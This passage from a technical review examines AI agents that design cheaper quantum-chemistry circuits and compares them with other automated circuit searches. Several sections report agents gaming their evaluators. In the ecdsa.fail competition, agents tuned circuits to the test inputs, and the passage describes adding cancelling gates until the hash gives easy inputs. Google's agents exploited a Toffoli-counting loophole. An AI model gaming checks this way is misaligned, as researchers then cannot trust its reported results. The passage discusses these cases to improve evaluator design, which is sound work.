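Pocrnic and colleagues avoid these by averaging plus and minus signs. In the basic form of their method, a register holds an equal superposition of the numbers m from 0 to M − 1. The circuit gives m a plus sign if mr is less than M, and alternating signs otherwise. If M is 16 and r is 4, the numbers 0 to 3 get a plus sign and the signs of the other 12 cancel, so the average is 4/16, which equals 1/r. To avoid the square root, the circuit checks whether m²r² is less than M². The drawback is that, with a 30-qubit register for m, this check requires multiplying two long numbers.

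The new circuit uses a polynomial but never multiplies anything to evaluate it. It divides the possible values of r² into intervals and approximates 1/r on each with a cubic polynomial in a form named after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein:

w₀(1 − s)³ + 3w₁s(1 − s)² + 3w₂s²(1 − s) + w₃s³

Here s is the position within the interval, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and the four coefficients w come from a lookup table. The factors that multiply them are the probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in three tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability s. The circuit can therefore produce the factors by "tossing coins":

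1. It prepares three registers, each in an equal superposition of numbers between 0 and 1.
2. It compares each register with s and counts how many hold a smaller number. The count is k.
3. It looks up the coefficient w for that interval and that k.

At the midpoint of an interval, s is ½, so each register holds a smaller number in half of its superposition. The counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 then have weights 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. For example, on an interval where r² runs from 4 to 8, the coefficients 0.5, 0.417, 0.383 and 0.354 match the height and slope of 1/r at both ends. Their weighted average is 0.407, while the true value of 1/r at r² = 6 is 0.408.

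The circuit keeps all four values of k in superposition, rather than measuring k or picking one value at random, and the block encoding adds up their contributions with the right weights. With 512 stored coefficients, the whole evaluation takes 3,060 T gates, compared with 19,800 in the baseline.

### Counting out the charges

An oxygen nucleus has a charge of 8, so it attracts an electron eight times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus does at the same distance. The circuit therefore has to give oxygen eight times the weight of hydrogen when it selects a nucleus.

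The baseline does this with alias sampling, which can create any set of weights to any chosen precision. It prepares the weights for the two particles separately, so some of the "pairs" it selects are the same particle twice. Removing these pairs takes a round of amplitude amplification, the technique behind Grover's search, so the program runs alias sampling six times for each preparation.

Nuclear charges are whole numbers, so they don't need such a general method. The agents' circuit creates an equal superposition of many branches and uses ordinary reversible logic to assign them to the nuclei. Each carbon gets six branches, each nitrogen seven, the oxygen eight and each hydrogen one, for a total of 187. Every branch then applies the interaction of a single unit of charge. The circuit also prepares all its other weights by counting branches, which reduces this part of the step from 22,500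 T gates to 1,256.

The agents combined ideas from earlier work and proved that the resulting circuit works. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulations of Chemistry in First Quantization* proposed assigning branches to fixed nuclei and used erasable copies for another part of the calculation. The coin-tossing method comes from work on simulating probabilities with ordinary computers.

| T gates per walk step | Baseline | New circuit |
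|---|---|---|
| Bringing the pair's coordinates together | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Evaluating 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Everything else | about 900 | 774 |
| Total | about 90,000 | about 30,200 |

The first two changes in the table save about 21,000 to 22,000 T gates each, and the third saves nearly 17,000. "Everything else" in the new circuit includes 76 T gates for the rotations whose angles nobody has computed yet. More than 80% of the remaining T gates copy coordinates, so any large further saving per step would have to come from reducing that copying.

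### Rebuilding the gain

| | Published baseline | Refined baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 6,198 | 6,198 | 6,033 |
| Walk steps | 12.1 million | 8.93 million | 3.33 million |
| T gates in total | 1.09 × 10¹² | 8.04 × 10¹¹ | 1.00 × 10¹¹ |
| Q·T | 6.77 × 10¹⁵ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ |

Compared with the refined baseline, the new circuit uses 2.98 times fewer T gates per step, 2.68 times fewer steps and 1.03 times fewer qubits. Multiplying these gives 8.2.

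The three changes explain the saving per step. The number of steps also fell, because λ fell from 216,000 hartree to 80,450. Shirobokov and colleagues attribute the lower value to evaluating λ for a box 44 ångströms (4.4 nanometres) wide "together with potential shifting", but don't separate the two effects.

Potential shifting subtracts a constant from an interaction, which doesn't affect the motion. If the energy of a pair lies between 0 and 3 hartree, subtracting 1.5 leaves a range from −1.5 to 1.5, so the pair adds half as much to λ. But Pocrnic and colleagues had already included this reduction in their λ.

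The width of the box matters more. Pocrnic and colleagues also list it as 44 ångströms, but their formula for λ then gives about 103,000 hartree, less than half the value they report. With a width of 44 bohr (the atomic unit of length, 0.53 ångströms), it gives 216,000 hartree. The formula also reproduces their values for four other reactions only if the widths are in bohr. The published estimate therefore seems to contain a unit error and to describe a box only 23 ångströms wide.

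Google's specification uses the printed 44 ångströms. Both circuits divide the box into 256 positions in each direction, so the wider box has a coarser grid. This lowers the largest electrical and kinetic energies that the grid can represent, which lowers λ. The difference in width accounts for a factor of about 2.1 in the 2.7-fold drop in steps. The remaining factor of about 1.28 may come from a better way of shifting the potential, but neither study explains it.

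If both circuits simulated the same 44-ångström box, the gain would be about 3.9-fold instead of 8.22-fold. The coarser grid in Google's specification has a spacing of 0.326 bohr, which is within the limit of about 0.34 bohr that Pocrnic and colleagues' own rule sets for oxygen nuclei at 30 °C.

A second discrepancy makes the baseline too low. Pocrnic and colleagues' formula gives about 23,300 Toffolis for swapping two particles in and back, more than the 22,000 they report for the entire walk step. The reported total apparently counts the swaps in only one direction. Counting both directions would raise the baseline to about 136,000 T gates per step. With both discrepancies corrected, the gain would be roughly six-fold.

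### A stricter test and a wider one

The new circuit also has to meet a stricter error limit. The published guarantee covers only the part of the final state in which the ancillas have returned to 0, while Google's specification also counts the rest. By that measure, the baseline's error is only guaranteed to be below about 0.041, four times the limit for the new circuit.

This makes little difference to the comparison, because greater accuracy takes few extra gates. Pocrnic and colleagues calculated that an error limit a billion times stricter would raise the Toffoli count by only about half. A limit four times stricter would add a few percent at most.

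The other restriction probably mattered more. To match the baseline, the specification also covers states that break the Pauli exclusion principle, so the agents couldn't use the cosine method that lowered λ so much in the fusion program.

Nobody has calculated how much a specification limited to physical states would save. The saving would probably be smaller than in the fusion program, because a larger share of λ comes from kinetic energy, which the cosine method doesn't reduce. The kinetic part is about 13,000 hartree in the wider box by Pocrnic and colleagues' formula. If that figure also holds for the new circuit, removing all the electrical interactions would lower λ only about six-fold.

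## How did the enzyme calculation become 2.5 times cheaper?

The fusion and photochemistry programs simulate moving particles, while the enzyme program calculates the possible energies of electrons around fixed nuclei.

Cytochrome P450 enzymes break down most medicines. According to *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450* (Goings, White and colleagues, 2022), humans have 57 kinds, and two of them process more than 70% of all drugs. The enzymes usually insert an oxygen atom between a carbon atom and a hydrogen atom, which prepares the drug for further breakdown. Drug designers need to predict how the enzymes will change a drug, because a drug that they break down too readily leaves the body too soon, and some of the products can be toxic.

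The reaction goes through at least eight intermediates. The one that reacts with the drug is Compound I, which has an iron atom in the middle of a flat ring, with an oxygen atom on one side and a sulfur atom on the other. An orbital can hold two electrons with opposite spins, but three of Compound I's electrons are unpaired, meaning they each have an orbital to themselves. The molecule is in a quartet state if all three spins point the same way, and in a doublet state if one points the other way. It also has a sextet state, with five unpaired electrons.

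How Compound I reacts depends on these spin states, so chemists want to know which has the lowest energy and how much more energy the others have. Approximate methods disagree about the order, and small changes in the surrounding protein can alter it. An error in one stage can also spoil the prediction for the whole reaction.

Google's model has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals. Each orbital needs two qubits, one for each spin direction, for a total of 116. A qubit is 1 if an electron occupies the orbital with that spin. This encoding builds in the Pauli exclusion principle, because one qubit can't represent two electrons. The specification described earlier allows a root-mean-square error of 1 millihartree (0.001 hartree) for every state within 100 millihartree of the lowest-energy state.

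### Reading an energy from a rotation

A walk step rotates the phase of a state with a definite energy by an angle that depends on the energy. Measuring the state after one step wouldn't reveal the angle, because a phase shared by the whole state has no effect on measurements. Phase estimation gets around this by comparing different numbers of steps:

1. The circuit prepares a counter register in a superposition of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.
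2. It applies as many walk steps as the counter says, so the amplitude for count n turns by n times the angle.
3. An inverse quantum Fourier transform converts this pattern of phases into a number, which the circuit measures.

With a two-qubit counter and an angle of 90°, the amplitudes for the counts 0 to 3 after the walk steps are ½, ½i, −½ and −½i. The inverse transform tests four possible angles, 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, by turning each amplitude back by its count times the angle and adding the results. The turned amplitudes all point in the same direction for 90° and cancel for the other three angles, so the measurement always gives 1, meaning one quarter turn. If the angle lies between two of the tested values, the measurement usually gives one of those two. Each additional counter qubit halves the spacing between the tested angles but doubles the number of walk steps, so halving the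 error in the energy takes twice as many steps.

The number of steps also depends on where the energy lies in the range that the circuit can represent. The angle is the arccosine of the energy on a scale from −1 to 1, so a small change in energy changes the angle more near the ends of that scale. Low, King and colleagues (2025), in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, exploit this by writing the Hamiltonian as a sum of squares plus a constant. The squares can't add up to a negative energy, so no energy can be lower than the constant. The method saves the most steps when the lowest energy is close to the constant.

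In the enzyme model, the scale covers about 195 hartree, and the relevant energies are about 5 hartree above its bottom end. The angle changes about three times as fast there as in the middle of the scale, so a third as many steps are enough. In the formula for the number of steps, an effective value of about 31 hartree replaces the λ of 97 hartree.

### How the baseline halved

Caesura, Cortes and colleagues (2025) had already reduced λ from 389 to 131 hartree in *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer*, partly by adding terms to the Hamiltonian that vanish for states with exactly 63 electrons. These terms change only the energies of states with a different number of electrons, which the calculation never uses. Low and colleagues had also combined similar terms with spectrum amplification and a more compact description of the forces between electrons.

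| Estimate | Logical qubits | T gates | Q·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goings and colleagues | 1,434 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Caesura and colleagues | 999 | 6.8 × 10⁹ | 6.8 × 10¹² |
| Low and colleagues (published baseline) | 1,150 | 1.96 × 10⁹ | 2.26 × 10¹² |
| Refined baseline | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 1.09 × 10¹² |
| New circuit | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

The first three rows convert published Toffoli counts at four T gates each.

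The new paper, which Low co-wrote, lowers the published baseline considerably before making the comparison. Most of that reduction comes from storing rotation angles more efficiently. The published circuit holds 57 angles of 15 bits at once in 855 qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues dropped two bits from each angle that are always zero, as Caesura and colleagues had suggested, which reduced the register to 741 qubits. They then used compilation methods from *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (2026) to load the angles in three batches of 19, which cut the register to 247 qubits. The refined circuit uses 21% more Toffolis per step than the published one, but far fewer qubits.

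They also corrected a mismatch in the published calculation, which had compared energies from two slightly different Hamiltonians and so overestimated the number of steps. The refined baseline takes about 49,060 steps instead of 51,510.

The new circuit would be about a 5.2-fold improvement on the published figure. A factor of about 2.1 comes from refining the baseline, mostly with methods that people had already developed, and the agents contributed the remaining factor of 2.49.

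### One qubit for each choice

Each term in the Hamiltonian involves a mixture of the 58 orbitals. To apply a term, the circuit uses 57 rotations to turn the mixture into a single orbital, acts on that orbital and then undoes the rotations. Each mixture has its own 57 angles. The baseline stores the chosen mixture as a binary number and uses that number to look up the angles in a table. Each lookup returns only one batch of angles, so the baseline needs five lookups every time it applies a mixture, which it does twice per walk step.

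The agents' circuit instead uses a one-hot register, which has one qubit for each choice and sets only the chosen one to 1. Suppose there are four mixtures, and a certain bit of an angle should be 0 for A and 1 for the others:

| Mixture | Binary | One-hot | Angle bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 1000 | 0 |
| B | 01 | 0100 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 0010 | 1 |
| D | 11 | 0001 | 1 |

With the binary register, the angle bit is 1 unless both qubits are 0, and computing this takes a Toffoli gate. The one-hot register needs only three controlled-NOTs, one from each of the qubits for B, C and D, and no T gates. At most one of those qubits is 1, so the angle bit becomes 1 for mixtures B, C and D and stays 0 otherwise.

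Building the one-hot register takes about as many T gates as one table lookup. After that, the circuit can produce any bit of any angle without further lookups. It can produce each bit when a rotation needs it, so it no longer needs the 247-qubit register for storing angles.

The drawback of one-hot encoding is that its register needs more qubits. Caesura and colleagues had tried it for the same enzyme, with a register of up to 218 qubits, and found it slightly worse than binary for this reason. They suggested that future work might mix the two encodings.

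The new circuit replaces the angle register with a one-hot register. It has to distinguish up to 290 mixtures at a time, and using one qubit for each would make the one-hot register larger than the angle register. Each one-hot qubit therefore stands for a pair of mixtures, and one further qubit records which of the two the circuit has chosen. This takes 145 one-hot qubits, which the circuit sets up with 296 T gates.

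Choosing between the two mixtures in a pair would normally take an extra AND for every angle bit. But each rotation also depends on a control qubit, and the baseline already uses one AND per angle bit for that control. The agents found a formula that uses those same ANDs for both the control and the choice, plus one extra AND per rotation.

The circuit looks up the weights of the terms using a similar mixture of encodings, a 126-qubit one-hot register and a five-bit binary number. Each lookup takes 390 T gates instead of 1,968. The two one-hot registers would need 271 qubits if they existed at the same time, but the circuit builds them one after the other in a shared workspace.

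### Spin swaps and the final count

The circuit also needs fewer T gates to handle spin. The baseline performs its rotations only on the qubits for spin-up electrons. When a term concerns spin-down electrons, the baseline swaps their 58 qubits into place and later swaps them back. A qubit in superposition controls these swaps, and each walk step contains four blocks of them.

Swapping two qubits leaves |00⟩, |11⟩ and |01⟩ + |10⟩ unchanged and reverses the sign of |01⟩ − |10⟩. A block of 58 swaps therefore reverses the overall sign if an odd number of the pairs are in that last state, and otherwise does nothing. The new circuit computes whether that number is odd and applies a single controlled sign change. This takes as many T gates as one block of swaps, but two neighbouring blocks use the same result, so the total number of T gates halves.

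| T gates per walk step | Baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Decoding the index | 264 | 440 |
| Spin swaps | 928 | 464 |
| Preparing the weights, outer stage | 1,032 | 598 |
| Preparing the weights, inner stage | 5,888 | 2,264 |
| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

The one-hot registers account for 96% of the saving. The smaller total applies to 45,440 of the new circuit's 47,487 steps. During those steps, the circuit borrows 11 qubits from the phase-estimation counter that are not yet in use. The last 127 steps have no qubits left to borrow, so each takes 37,642 T gates. Adding 11 qubits to the circuit instead would have had much the same effect, so borrowing improves Q·T by only about 3%.

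The circuit uses 1.67 times fewer T gates per step and 1.44 times fewer qubits. It also takes 3% fewer steps, mainly because the agents proved a tighter upper limit on the lowest energy, which let them place the energy window closer to the floor. Together, these give the 2.49-fold gain.

### What ordinary computers can already do

Ordinary computers can now solve this benchmark, mainly with the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG). This method stores a quantum state as a chain of tables, one for each orbital. Larger tables make the result more accurate but take more time and memory.

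In 2022, Goings and colleagues completed a 43-orbital calculation with DMRG. They estimated that 58 orbitals would take about a month, with no guarantee of an accurate answer, while a quantum computer with 4.6 million physical qubits would need 73 hours. In 2024, Menczer, van Damme and colleagues ran the 58-orbital calculation on a single machine with eight graphics processors (*Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method*). Their program shortens typical calculations of this kind from many days to a few hours.

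They found the doublet and quartet only about 0.1 millihartree apart, a tenth of the error that Google's specification allows. The new circuit therefore couldn't reliably determine which of those two is lower, though it could easily distinguish the sextet, which is about 75 millihartree higher. Reducing the error to 0.05 millihartree would take about 20 times as many walk steps in either circuit.

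DMRG can also help a quantum computer by supplying a good starting state, but loading that state takes gates that the estimate leaves out. For FeMoco, an iron and molybdenum cluster that bacteria use to convert nitrogen into ammonia, Low and colleagues report that phase estimation takes about 10⁹ Toffolis and preparing a good starting state takes between 0.76 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10⁹. If preparation in the enzyme baseline took as many T gates as phase estimation, the new circuit would reduce the total T count only 1.27-fold, compared with 1.72-fold for phase estimation alone.

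A simpler starting state might avoid much of this work. Goings and colleagues found that the best single arrangement of electrons in orbitals overlaps well enough with the true lowest-energy state in models of up to 43 orbitals. The computer may need more runs, but each run needs very little preparation.

### Would the saving carry over to larger models?

The spin question needs more than 58 orbitals. When Goings and colleagues added an approximate correction for the missing orbitals to their smaller models, the sextet sometimes became the lowest state instead of the highest. They estimated that a calculation with about 500 orbitals would take 9,000 logical qubits and 1.5 trillion Toffolis using 2022 methods, about 1,200 times the Q·T of their 58-orbital estimate. Menczer and colleagues also call for larger models, and expect DMRG to handle well over 100 orbitals across several machines.

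Shirobokov and colleagues expect the saving to carry over to these larger models. This is plausible for the T gates, since a one-hot register replaces repeated lookups in a model of any size. The saving in qubits is less certain because the register grows with the number of mixtures.

In a rough calculation based on published descriptions of other molecules, the paired one-hot register would have about 540 qubits for a ruthenium catalyst with 150 orbitals, while three batches of 13-bit angles would need about 650. For a 76-orbital model of FeMoco, the one-hot register would have about 450 qubits and the angle register only 325. The agents' design would therefore need more qubits than the baseline for this part of the FeMoco circuit, unless designers placed more than two mixtures on each qubit or found a description with fewer mixtures.

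The search also left out the choice of description. Describing the forces between electrons in 58 orbitals takes millions of numbers. Researchers compress these numbers by factorising them, much as one can store a large multiplication table by keeping only its row and column headings.

Google kept this factorisation fixed, so its gain could not come from the source of much of the earlier progress. In the speed-up that Caesura and colleagues reported, the better factorisation contributed a factor of 8.2 and circuit changes only 1.12. The two studies measure different things, but a 2.49-fold gain from the circuit alone is large by comparison.

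A search that could change the factorisation might have reduced the computation further, but it would need a reliable test of the compressed Hamiltonian's accuracy. The usual test compares energies for the state with the most unpaired electrons, which approximate methods handle best. The enzyme model's error of 0.28 millihartree comes from this test and is already larger than the gap between the doublet and quartet. Low and colleagues warn that the test can also miss much larger errors. For a cluster of four iron and four sulfur atoms, it gave an error of 0.004 millihartree, while a DMRG calculation of a state with fewer unpaired electrons gave 8.4 millihartree. Caesura and colleagues found no such disagreement for the P450 model with their own factorisation. But an automated search would try many factorisations and could select one that passes the test despite a large error, so the specification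 would need a proved limit on the error.

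## How does this compare with other AI searches for quantum circuits?

Other AI searches for quantum circuits also need a reliable test. They differ mainly in how they check a candidate circuit, which largely determines what they can look for.

### Fewer T gates for the same operation

The earliest of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum, doesn't use a language model. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024) describes how it removes T gates from an existing circuit without changing what the circuit does.

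A Toffoli without spare qubits shows where such savings come from. Apart from two Hadamards, it only reverses the sign of the amplitude when three bits a, b and c are all 1. Seven T gates can do this with 45° turns that cancel or add up, as in the inner-product blocks of Google's arcsin circuit. Four T gates act on a, b, c and a ⊕ b ⊕ c, and three inverse T gates act on a ⊕ b, a ⊕ c and b ⊕ c. If two neighbouring Toffolis both have a T gate on the same bit or XOR, those two gates merge into a Clifford gate, which doesn't add to the T count.

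AlphaTensor-Quantum looks for a smaller set of XORs for the whole circuit at once. It uses a three-dimensional table, or tensor, to record which triples of qubits affect the phase together. Each T gate contributes a simple pattern, and a set of T gates is correct if its patterns add up to the circuit's tensor modulo 2. Clifford gates alone can correct any remaining difference. The system learned by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) to reach this sum with as few patterns as possible.

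The check is exact, and the table it uses is small. A 60-qubit circuit has about 10¹⁸ amplitudes, but its table has only 216,000 entries. Larger circuits had to be split into pieces. On circuits that didn't need splitting, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched or beat every earlier method of reducing T gates. A conventional solver confirmed that its results for circuits with up to 20 T gates were the best this approach allows. AlphaTensor-Quantum also found a way of multiplying in finite fields that resembles Karatsuba's algorithm, a well-known shortcut for multiplying large numbers.

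*Reusability Report* (2025) could reproduce only some of the system's results, because the code for turning a circuit into a tensor and the exact training settings weren't available. The system is also less convenient to use than older optimisers, which return a circuit directly, because it needs many training steps.

The larger limitation is that AlphaTensor-Quantum can't change the operation a circuit performs. Google's new arcsin circuit replaces a square root with 440 quadratics, so its answers differ slightly from the old circuit's but stay within the permitted error. AlphaTensor-Quantum could never make that change, although it could in principle find something like the new circuit's inner-product blocks.

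### A test that made larger changes possible

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to search through programs. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) lists it among the systems that have improved on the best-known constructions in mathematics. If the program is a script that writes a circuit, one edit can replace a whole method of arithmetic. The search then needs an evaluator that can tell whether a circuit changed that much still works.

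In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), Ryan Babbush and colleagues estimated what a quantum computer would need to break secp256k1, the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. The attack repeatedly adds points on the curve, and the team had two circuits for this step. One uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates, and the other uses at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

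Publishing the circuits could have helped attackers, so the team kept them secret. It instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm, without seeing the circuits, that they passed a test. The team introduced kickmix circuits for this purpose, and Google later used them for arcsin. The test ran each circuit on 9,024 inputs derived from the circuit's own hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Changing even one gate produces a different set of inputs, so a designer can't simply tune the circuit to a known list.

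Passing 9,024 tests rules out a failure rate above 1% with near certainty, according to Khattar and colleagues' formula. A 1% failure rate could still shift the probability of a later measurement result by as much as 20 percentage points.

A public competition called ecdsa.fail soon adopted the simulator and the test. According to Khattar and colleagues, more than 100 people took part, most of them with no background in quantum computing, and their AI coding agents cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an entry that uses 893 qubits, 24% fewer than Google's smaller circuit. These results improve on estimates that specialists had published a few months earlier.

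The competition also exposed a weakness in sampled tests. Crichigno and Flammia cite it as a case where agents tuned approximate circuits to the evaluator's test inputs. The hash makes this harder, but an agent can keep adding pairs of gates that cancel out until the hash gives it an easy set of inputs. A circuit that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing 9,024 random tests. Several thousand harmless edits would be enough to get it through, and each takes only seconds to test. Khattar and colleagues therefore mix a secret number into the hash for their own competition, so entrants can't predict which inputs an edit will produce.

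### Claude's eight circuits

The first large search by a research group appeared on 15 October 2026. Gu and colleagues, from Harvard and Anthropic, gave a language model eight tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, physical simulation and number theory. Its circuits for seven of the tasks used fewer Toffoli gates and qubits than the best earlier designs. For the eighth, it found a new kind of circuit for modular inversion, the most demanding part of adding points on an elliptic curve.

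The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), explains that the model wrote circuits in Python and a separate program checked the output, the phase and whether the workspace was clean. The score was the number of Toffolis times the number of qubits. For a circuit whose only non-Clifford gates are Toffolis, this is Google's Q·T divided by four, so the two projects rewarded nearly the same thing.

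A modular inverse is the counterpart of a reciprocal in arithmetic where numbers wrap around. Modulo 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Ordinary computers can find inverses with a method called divsteps, which takes a long series of simple steps and chooses between branches at each one. A quantum version has to be reversible, so it can't discard the record of which branches it took, and storing the whole record takes many qubits.

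Claude's circuit works out some of the earlier choices from the numbers that remain. Halving modulo 7 shows how this works in a simpler case. An even number is halved, so 4 becomes 2. An odd number first has 7 added to it, so 3 becomes 10 and then 5. Even numbers always give results below 3.5, and odd numbers give results above it. One comparison shows whether the original number was even or odd, so the circuit can erase the qubit that recorded this. The comparison takes gates, as does its equivalent in divsteps, so the new design recomputes the choices that are easy to recover and stores the others.

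Antipov (2026) reports in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, a Russian news report, that Claude's first rules for recovering the choices worked only on small examples. Claude then derived a general formula, tested it numerically and proved it in Lean. The search took 53 hours, and people gave the initial instructions and occasionally asked it to explore more widely. One version of the circuit uses 17 times fewer gates than the most compact earlier design and 12% more qubits, so the product of the two falls about 15-fold. This comparison makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because a design that uses as few qubits as possible usually needs more gates.

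Antipov also describes a decoder for Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in digital data. The decoder is part of decoded quantum interferometry, a quantum algorithm for optimisation problems. The earlier circuit followed Euclid's algorithm, whose sequence of steps depends on the data. Claude switched to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which repeats similar steps a fixed number of times. After further changes, the most resource-intensive part of the decoder needed about one-twelfth as many gates.

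It then ran 403 million simulations to see how much memory the decoder needed for unusual intermediate values. The decoder nearly always had to store at most one, so the circuit reserves 19 qubits for it instead of the hundreds the worst case would require. About one run in 10,000 needs more memory and fails, which the task allowed.

### Exact checks for small pieces

Crichigno and Flammia, who both work at the quantum software company Phasecraft, chose tasks in which an ordinary computer can check every solution exactly. Their competing agents, which also ran on Claude models, made 19 verified submissions on three problems that arise when programmers translate a simulation into gates.

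The first problem is to represent electrons and similar particles with qubits. An encoding turns each basic operation on the particles into a string of X, Y and Z gates, and longer strings make a simulation take more work. The encoding is valid if any two strings anticommute, meaning that reversing their order reverses the sign. A computer can check each pair by counting the positions where the strings conflict. For a lattice of 225 sites, it checks about 101,000 pairs and doesn't need to simulate 225 qubits.

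The agents reduced the total length for this lattice to 10,749. That is 37% below the standard Jordan–Wigner encoding, 23% below the best published value, and 11% below the strongest conventional encoding that Crichigno and Flammia scored themselves, which had a length of 12,020.

The second problem is to move qubits next to each other on a 64-qubit grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. The agents used 73% fewer swaps than a standard method, but the two researchers had already found that a simple greedy rule beats that method in every case they tried. The third problem is to build certain eight-qubit circuits, and the agents reduced the number of controlled-NOT gates by up to 66%. The checker can test these circuits on all 256 inputs.

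None of these tasks matches Google's, and two of the three gains wouldn't change Q·T, which doesn't count swaps or controlled-NOTs. Those gains matter most for machines without full error correction, where every two-qubit gate adds noise.

Crichigno and Flammia's more useful contribution to projects like Google's may be how they test the checker. Before a search starts, the checker must reproduce a solved case and published results, and reject a set of deliberately broken solutions. A first draft of the third checker failed that last test. It compared only phases, so a circuit could have left out its uncomputation and passed using half the resources. The same procedure showed that the true minimum for a nine-site lattice is 201, not the published 237. Google's teams found at least one comparable loophole, in how a specification counted Toffoli gates, only after agents had exploited it.

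*Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) applies the same approach one level lower, to the physical qubits that make up logical ones. Its language model writes Python programs for circuits of Clifford gates and measurements, such as circuits that move a logical qubit from one error-correcting code to another. Ordinary computers can simulate these circuits efficiently, so the evaluator can check exactly whether they tolerate faults. Google's estimates leave out this work, and it doesn't overlap with any of the five programs.

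### An open challenge with proofs

ForShor is the closest to Google's project in method. In *Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm with O(n^{2+ε}) gate cost*, Suresh, Courtney and colleagues (2026) invite people and AI agents to submit factoring circuit designs, which Lean then checks. The paper is dated 17 November, eight days after Google's first version.

Most of the gates in Shor's algorithm perform multiplication. With the method taught in school, factoring an n-bit number takes roughly n³ gates. Splitting the numbers into pieces can reduce this. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, one can calculate 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. The number of tens is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. This takes three small multiplications instead of four. If each number is split into k pieces, 2k − 1 multiplications are enough instead of k²,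 and each of those can be split again. Using more pieces lowers the growth rate towards n² gates but requires more additions.

Entrants submit a policy, which specifies how many pieces to use at each size and the order of the additions. One policy might use three pieces for numbers of at least 40 bits, two for 14 to 39 bits and ordinary multiplication below that. Lean checks that the arithmetic produces the right intermediate values, that no step discards a nonzero bit and that every register returns to its starting value. Suresh and colleagues have already proved that any policy that meets these conditions gives a correct circuit for the quantum part of the algorithm.

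Even this narrow search is hard. As numbers grow from 60 to 66 bits, the best first split changes from two pieces to three and back twice. For 2,048-bit numbers, the size used in RSA-2048, an exact program finds the best policy in 5.6 seconds with two pieces and in about four minutes with up to three. With eight, Suresh and colleagues estimate that proving the best known design optimal would take 3.2 × 10⁵¹ hours on one processor core, which is why they offer the problem to agents.

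ForShor and Google's library differ in how much a contributor has to prove. A ForShor entrant proves a few conditions about a short list of additions and reuses everything else, but can't submit a circuit outside this family. Google's agents can submit any circuit, but have to prove that it works from start to finish. ForShor's entries should also be easier for people to understand, which Suresh and colleagues had in mind when they restricted them.

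### What testing can and can't replace

Testing a circuit is much faster than proving it correct. Khattar and colleagues' software builds a decoder circuit with 86 million gates in under five seconds and checks 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds. An agent can therefore reject a failed idea and try another within minutes, without explaining why either should work.

Tests also make it easy to accept rare failures, as Claude's decoder shows. A circuit that fails on one input in 10,000 would not meet Google's photochemistry specification, because the error limit applies to every state, including one made up entirely of such inputs. A Lean specification could allow rare failures too, but the agents would then have to prove how rare they are. The 403 million simulations would be evidence that failures are rare, but not a proof.

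A test has to check the right things, though. *Context-Verified, Error-Budget-Aware Decomposition Selection for Toffoli Networks* (2026) tried a language-model search on circuits of at most ten qubits. With a weak check, one of the 14 accepted circuits didn't work as a subroutine. With a rigorous check, the search got three circuits down to 18, 25 and 39 two-qubit gates, while the study's own conventional optimiser got them down to 18, 17 and 23. On small problems, a specialised search that can try many combinations can match or beat a language model.

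It is harder to tell how much of Google's work needed proofs. The table lists the main idea behind each gain and whether kickmix tests could have checked it.

| Program | Main idea | Could tests check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | Separate quadratics on 440 intervals | Yes, for all but the last 11% of savings |
| Search | Searching through sets of candidates | No |
| Fusion | Moving electrons to a position grid and limiting short-range energies | Only some components |
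| Photochemistry | Copying coordinates and sampling 1/r | Mostly, one component at a time |
| Enzyme | One-hot registers for choosing terms | Mostly, one component at a time |

The photochemistry and enzyme entries are surprising. No test could come close to checking the complete simulations, but their components for copying coordinates, comparing numbers and reading tables are all reversible logic. An agent could have improved these components using a test, and researchers could have worked out by hand how they fit into the simulation, as they did for the earlier circuits.

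Khattar and colleagues, five of whom also worked on Google's paper, have started such a competition, with $150,000 in prizes. One of its three benchmarks is calculating 1/√x, which dominates some fusion simulations. Another covers the lookup tables and rotations in the same type of chemistry circuit as the enzyme program. The third is Reed–Solomon decoding, which Claude had improved a week earlier. The score uses formulas for parts that tests can't handle. Khattar and colleagues report that their own agents have already made significant improvements on these benchmarks, and will publish the circuits when the competition ends. The results should give a better idea of how far agents could have got with the enzyme circuit using tests alone.

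For fusion, testing components would probably have missed the main idea, which reduces the number of walk steps but adds gates to each step. An agent asked to improve the 1/√x routine could have made it smaller, but would have had no reason to move all the electrons to a grid or use interference to limit their energy. The search programs have no equivalent test because their gains are for lists of unlimited length.

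### Which claims to novelty hold up?

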